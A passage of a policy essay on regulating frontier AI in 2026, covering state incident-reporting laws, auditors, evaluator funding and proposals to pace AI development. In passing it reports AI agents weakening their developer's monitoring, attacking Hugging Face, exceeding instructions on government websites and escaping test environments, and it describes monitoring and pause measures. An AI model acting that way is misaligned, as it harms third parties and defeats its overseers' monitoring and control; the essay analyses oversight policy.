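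That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach. It would not cover an agent that weakened its own developer's monitoring without affecting anyone else's systems, like the one OpenAI described in October. The developer would have to report that incident only if it met SB 53's existing and much stricter test for deception. OpenAI understands these incidents better than almost anyone in government, so legislators should listen to it. But a company naturally proposes a definition it finds acceptable, so officials need their own experts to notice what the definition leaves out.

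On 18 September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave officials about two months to advise on wider incident reporting, mandatory verification of companies' safety documents, verifiers based inside the laboratories, and a "kill switch" for shutting down frontier models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the resulting recommendations. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards. It would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency or limit how far AI systems develop their own successors.

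These proposals would require verification of much of what the law now takes on trust. They came 120 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, which is fast for a government, but they have not yet changed any company's duties. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that California's bills ordinarily take effect the following January. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028, nearly eighteen months after the attack. An urgency clause would avoid the wait but needs a two-thirds vote.

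The power to shut down a model again raises the concern about democratic control. Officials need to be able to act within hours, but an order to switch off a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and businesses. A statute could state what evidence justifies an order, make the order expire after a couple of weeks unless a court extends it, and let the company appeal quickly.

California had already passed two laws on auditors in September, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Moses describes SB 813 as a voluntary scheme of state-approved verifiers, whose findings a court may consider if someone later sues the company. By May 2027, the state must publish its criteria for approving verifiers. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029.

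#### Weaknesses in the Carnegie report

Ziosi and colleagues say California needs to do more to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The state's November recommendations address all three, at least in principle. The report treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Companies and officials will settle these partly through habit, and habits formed in the first years may be hard to change.

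The report's list of contributors illustrates a risk of capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over those who regulate it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the California report of 2025, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, from the advisory group, has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has moved to the state's emergency services office. The report discloses all three moves, and they are not evidence that anyone slanted the analysis. But few people understand both frontier models and state law, and companies, regulators and research institutes all recruit from that small group.

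Lobbying affected the law itself more directly. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after pressure from the technology industry. Late amendments also left fewer employees eligible for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Moses considers the remaining protection fairly good, but a law that relies on company insiders to reveal false statements especially needs to protect as many of them as possible.

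### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the main differences concern audits, whistleblowers and local government.

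| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provisions | Protected, with monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern |
| Local AI rules | Barred | Not addressed | Barred |

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law. The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, still lists the milder version among the ten worst kinds of AI law, complaining of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements.

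Illinois' audit fills part of the gap in SB 53. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own policies, according to Fortune (2026), so it could approve a company that follows a weak policy.

How Illinois arranges for auditors to be paid may matter as much as what they examine. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them from a common pool and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits require more judgement than pollution readings, so the auditor's independence is probably more important.

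John Bailey argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Events in 2026 only partly support this. Disclosure duties are easier to write than safety standards, but they still have to specify what companies disclose, and California's did not cover the attack, which happened within seven months of the law taking effect.

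Because the three laws are similar, companies don't face conflicting duties. But the laws also share the same narrow definition of an incident, so three legislatures must each correct the same mistake. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, a June 2026 draft bill in Congress would extend the same model nationwide. If Congress copied the definitions without giving an agency power to update them, they would become much harder to correct.

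Pressure can also come from another level of government. A December 2025 presidential order threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or reversing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but the order did not stop the three frontier laws.

### Who reads the evidence

Revising laws as evidence arrives requires officials who can understand a test result and recognise what a company has left out. The table compares the three public bodies that do most of this work for frontier models. The budget and pay figures are the latest that are broadly comparable, but they come from different years.

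| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About €46.5 million for its launch in 2024 | £66 million for 2025–26 | Up to $10 million for 2026 |
| Pay for technical staff | Roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year on the contract scale | About £65,000 to £145,000 a year | Ordinary federal scale, which stops just below $200,000 |
| Access to models | Legal power to demand it since August 2026 | Agreements with companies | Agreements with companies |

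Europe's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but most did legal, policy or other work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. The UK institute has a larger technical team, with more than 100 staff, but its powers are weaker because it cannot legally compel companies to cooperate. The US centre's allocation is roughly a ninth of the UK institute's budget, although the centre's agreements cover companies with most of the world's frontier models.

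Leading AI companies advertise research jobs at more than $300,000 a year, often with shares on top. Governments can't match that for everyone, but the British scale shows that they can pay well above normal civil service rates. The sums are small compared with what is at stake. If each new evaluator cost the AI Office €150,000 a year, expanding the unit from 36 to the 100 that the code's drafters recommended would cost

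64 × €150,000 = €9.6 million a year.

That is less than 2 per cent of the €600 million maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

Fees on frontier developers could cover this, as fees on banks fund one of the main American banking supervisors. A legislature should set the fees itself, so that a company can't threaten to withdraw money from an agency that criticises it. Evaluators also need access to models, which higher pay doesn't provide. If they depend on voluntary agreements, even experienced evaluators may have to accept a company's timetable and choice of models.

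### The case for stable general law

In March 1928, two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the American east coast. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. No statute required radios, and most tug owners had not installed them. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway, because radios were cheap and a careful owner would have had them. The law still required only reasonable care, but new technology had changed what counted as reasonable.

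Supporters of general law argue that this kind of revision avoids most of the problems with adaptive regulation. It has no threshold to update, no agency for the industry to capture, and no review at which lobbyists can weaken the rule. Judges hear from both sides and publish their reasons. Companies that want to avoid legal trouble have a lasting incentive to take new precautions as they become available, even ones no official has thought of.

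California is testing how far its existing powers reach. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, and *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that a subpoena followed about a month later. Bonta sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its poor security made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). State officials had found that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so the lawsuit may show that other laws can reach conduct the AI statute missed, though a judgment could take years.

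However, general law is less predictable than it sounds. The tug owners learned that they needed radios only after their barges had sunk. A developer could not learn from a negligence statute whether reasonable care requires ten million or fifty million tokens per test, but a regulator could publish a figure and update it the next year.

Courts also need evidence, most of which AI companies hold. California could sue over the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had made it public. Reporting duties and audits would give courts evidence when a company would rather stay silent. SB 813 already links audits to liability by making an audit relevant to a later liability case without letting it decide the outcome.

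Legislators can therefore leave the general duty of care alone and revise only the thresholds, tests and reports that supply evidence about it. This limits how much lobbyists can weaken at each review and how much companies have to relearn. This approach does not help with harm too large for anyone to pay for. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that in court, whether its model causes $500 billion or $5 trillion in damage, and compensation cannot help people who have died.

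## Slowing development so that oversight can keep up

Legislators can speed up their own procedures only so far, and some harms are too large for any court to remedy afterwards. The alternative is to slow AI development. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that safe development depends on progress in making capable systems safe, on the ability to judge how risky a system is, and on the ability to hold capability back when safety requires it. Evaluations, assessors and incident reports mainly improve the ability to judge risk and do little to restrain capability.

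Pacing the frontier means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop the most capable AI. It is a proposed remedy for the pacing problem.

### The statement of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It later reached 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

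The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They think society may need the option to slow development, but that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone.

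The statement contains no limit, trigger or date, and its signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Staff at Google and Meta also signed, but their signatures don't commit their employers. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios.

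Critics quickly accused the industry of seeking regulatory capture and of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves (The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026)). The signatories answer that they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both slow down. Each still gains customers by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue. They could solve this by each promising to slow down as long as the other does, but only if each can check that the other is keeping its promise.

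### Four ways to slow development

On 5 August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, published four options in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote the options in under a week and called them tentative. They would start with the simplest and move towards the harder ones.

Under a temporary halt, companies would stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to require them to use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors would then have little to interpret, because any large job that doesn't serve a customer would break the rule. But the rule would also stop safety research that needs computing power, and a company could evade it by selling chip time to a friendly customer that did research on its behalf. Staff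 could also keep devising better training methods and apply them all when the halt ended. Lifland and colleagues therefore treat the halt as a stopgap.

**Minimum shares of computing.** A rule might require a company to use at least 70 per cent of its computing for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety work, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. In the hypothetical company from the compute-allocation audit example, this would cut the share for capabilities research from 64 per cent to 5 per cent or less. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the shares. The company would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would discourage it from using that share to develop trade secrets. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether a safety project also made models more capable.

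But publication would give competitors abroad the same results. A fixed share also allows more computing as the company grows, since 5 per cent of twice as many chips is twice as much computing. And customers might not want 70 per cent of a company's capacity, which would force it to cut prices or leave chips idle. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the minimums. Dean and Larsen later proposed a simpler rule that only caps the share for capabilities research, for example at 15 per cent.

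**A waiting period for AI that does AI research.** A rule could bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finishes training. At the recent rate of progress, about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, a nine-month-old model would be about 10 points behind the newest. The rule would slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

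Auditors would need to know which model was used for each research task, and staff could evade the rule by using a newer model through a customer's account. The rule would also have to define when training finishes, because a developer that updates its model every few weeks could claim that today's version is essentially last year's model.

**A maximum level of risk.** Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a limit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, below 1 per cent a month. A company with strong evidence of safety could move quickly, and companies would have a reason to choose safer methods even if these were less efficient.

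The example permits more danger than it may seem to. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent a month, the total over a year would be

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11, or 11 per cent.

If the limit applied separately to five companies and each took an independent risk equal to it, their combined risk over a year would be about 45 per cent. A much lower limit would be easier to defend but harder to apply, because nobody can reliably distinguish a monthly risk of 0.01 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

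In August, Lifland and colleagues called safety-case-based pacing their best guess at the ideal system, but said it would need more preparation. By November, the group was arguing against using it yet. Westover (2026) points out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors under commercial pressure would probably approve dangerous models. Westover adds that judging each deployment separately ignores other risks, such as theft of a company's training methods. As a stopgap, Westover prefers blunter rules, such as a six-month waiting period or a cap on research computing.

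### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training during 2026. These pauses are the best available evidence of how a slowdown works in practice.

| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | Duration | What the company did in the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | Isolated its research systems and extended monitoring |
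| Anthropic, about 1 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Restricted internet access and built a tool to block escapes from test environments |
| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | About four weeks | Tightened security and barred internet access |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Worked on alignment and on protecting the model's weights |

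OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused development for safety reasons. This is some evidence that a company will act on an if-then commitment, even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

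Much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products. In its research systems, the company put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by a model. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In July, OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages for five days. The new monitoring uses computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use, so it also slows training a little for as long as OpenAI keeps it.

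OpenAI paused training in September after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The incidents happened in the summer, so they don't prove that the August safeguards had failed. OpenAI expected to pause again as other problems emerged. On 23 October, it announced that training had resumed (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

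Public information about the length and scope of these pauses comes from OpenAI. Its August account names no outside body that confirmed the pause, and the company did not answer journalists who asked when the slowdown had begun (Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026)). METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack itself, but that does not establish whether particular chips then stood idle.

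Outsiders couldn't have checked the pause from test scores either. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on Epoch AI's index, and the margin of error for a single model can be several times larger. A competitor deciding whether to slow down as well would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account.

The pauses partly support the critics' claim that companies could stop on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused for weeks without an agreement. But three of the four pauses followed incidents, and each company chose what to stop and when to restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

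### How much time each measure might buy

Anthropic's six-week delay was the exception, since the company did not attribute it to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

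The two assessments measure different things. A six-week delay may matter a great deal to a company's competitive position, but Anthropic delayed one pretraining run while its researchers, and the models that help them, continued to develop better methods. Lifland's estimates suggest that a rule about which models may do research would have a much larger effect. Amodei has proposed a rule of this kind for the whole industry, with a waiting period initially of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try a 14-day period as an experiment.

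| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | The rapid acceleration that could follow once AI improves itself |

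The first three estimates are Lifland's, and the last is from Dean and Larsen. The estimates come from a group that wants slower development. The figures for the waiting periods are midpoints of very wide ranges and assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because a measure that doesn't affect most of the research process is unlikely to slow it much.

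### The case against slowing, and the replies

#### Foreign competition

Critics usually object that an American slowdown would let China take the lead. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, a cap that delayed American companies by a year would erase that lead. China has dismissed pacing as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, so American companies can't assume that China would slow down in return.

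Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, and weaker American models would give them less to learn from and less worth stealing. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American models. A slowdown would gain less time the more China can do without them.

People who favour slowing AI development disagree about whether to pause it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants to slow it while keeping export controls on chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research now and seek an agreement with China, and if China refused, would resume as slowly as possible without losing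 the lead. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk, and Amodei's essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

#### Lost benefits

A slowdown also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei, who supports slowing, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and has written about a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay would break even if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by

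10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points.

Many people who worry about extinction think a well-used year could achieve far more than that, while someone who considers the risk negligible will see only the drawbacks of slowing down.

The objection becomes stronger if development can't easily restart. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investors' confidence and that a pause would probably end it, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips. A 30-year delay would raise the break-even figure to 3.75 percentage points. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused while reportedly preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, so they evidently thought investors would tolerate a few weeks, but this is weak evidence that investors would tolerate a year. Rules that shift computing to customers would probably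 worry investors less than a halt, because the companies could keep selling their existing models.

The calculation also assumes that people would use the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone well enough for researchers to study how such behaviour goes wrong. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The security work during OpenAI's pauses is a modest example, though better barriers around an agent don't make the agent itself more trustworthy.

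#### Undefined targets

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. This lets supporters claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver and opponents attack rules that nobody has proposed. The limits on pretraining loss and on capabilities research discussed earlier are both hard to define precisely. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July statement and warned in a comment on it that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

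Vague targets are a good reason to prefer rules that need few definitions. A waiting period depends mainly on a date, so it avoids the contested estimate that a risk limit requires. Leicht expects governments to attempt some form of pacing soon in any case, and argues that they will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out the details first.

#### Concentrated power

Any body that can slow AI development has power over one of the world's most valuable industries and could favour some companies over others. Lifland and colleagues concede that a limit based on judgements of risk is especially vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. The export controls imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 show that this worry is realistic. Percentage caps would also favour the companies that already own the most chips.

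A slowdown that the companies arranged among themselves could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, and wants any power to block models to follow a defined administrative procedure. Supporters of slowing can add that an unrestricted race might concentrate power even more, if one company's AI began improving itself well before anyone else's.

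#### The US administration

The signatories addressed their proposal to the US government, which has not adopted it. In early November, President Trump accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Yet his administration kept Anthropic's models off the market for nineteen days, a more abrupt intervention than most regulators would make. The administration seems more willing to stop a particular model than to accept a standing rule that would also bind officials.

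Other American politicians are more receptive. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the statement and called for mandatory rules. The lead sponsors of the three state laws on frontier AI also called for coordinated pacing in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). States could regulate developers that do business in them, but they can't negotiate an agreement with China.

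### Why a slowdown depends on verification

Slowing AI development would still require governments to do much of the work of building better oversight. Dean and Larsen point out that any real slowdown must either reduce the inputs to AI development, such as computing or labour, or make companies use them less efficiently. Either way, a company can gain an advantage by hiding some of its chips and breaking the rule on them. Its competitors know this, so without verification they have little reason to slow down themselves.

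The chip registries and location checks described earlier would take about a year to build, and most methods that rival states would trust would take longer. A waiting period that delays development by two months would end before any of these were ready. A 15 per cent cap might delay development by a year, but companies would be most tempted to evade that kind of rule. Dean and Larsen don't expect a year to be enough to prevent a disaster, and would use it to establish a more durable arrangement.

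Governments could begin with a rule crude enough to work with existing methods. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could impose a slowdown on American companies today with almost no preparation. Officials can already meter a known data centre's electricity or order the centre to shut down. But the crudest rules also stop the most useful work, so governments would struggle to keep them in place while engineers developed better methods.

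The alternative is to build the checks while development continues. Companies could start publishing audited figures for their computing now, so that any later limit would rely on an already tested process. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could be a first trial. METR's staff inside the company could ask for the logs and check whether each new model did no research in its first two weeks. If they can't establish this at a company that invited them in, auditors would have little chance of enforcing a nine-month rule at a company that hadn't invited them.
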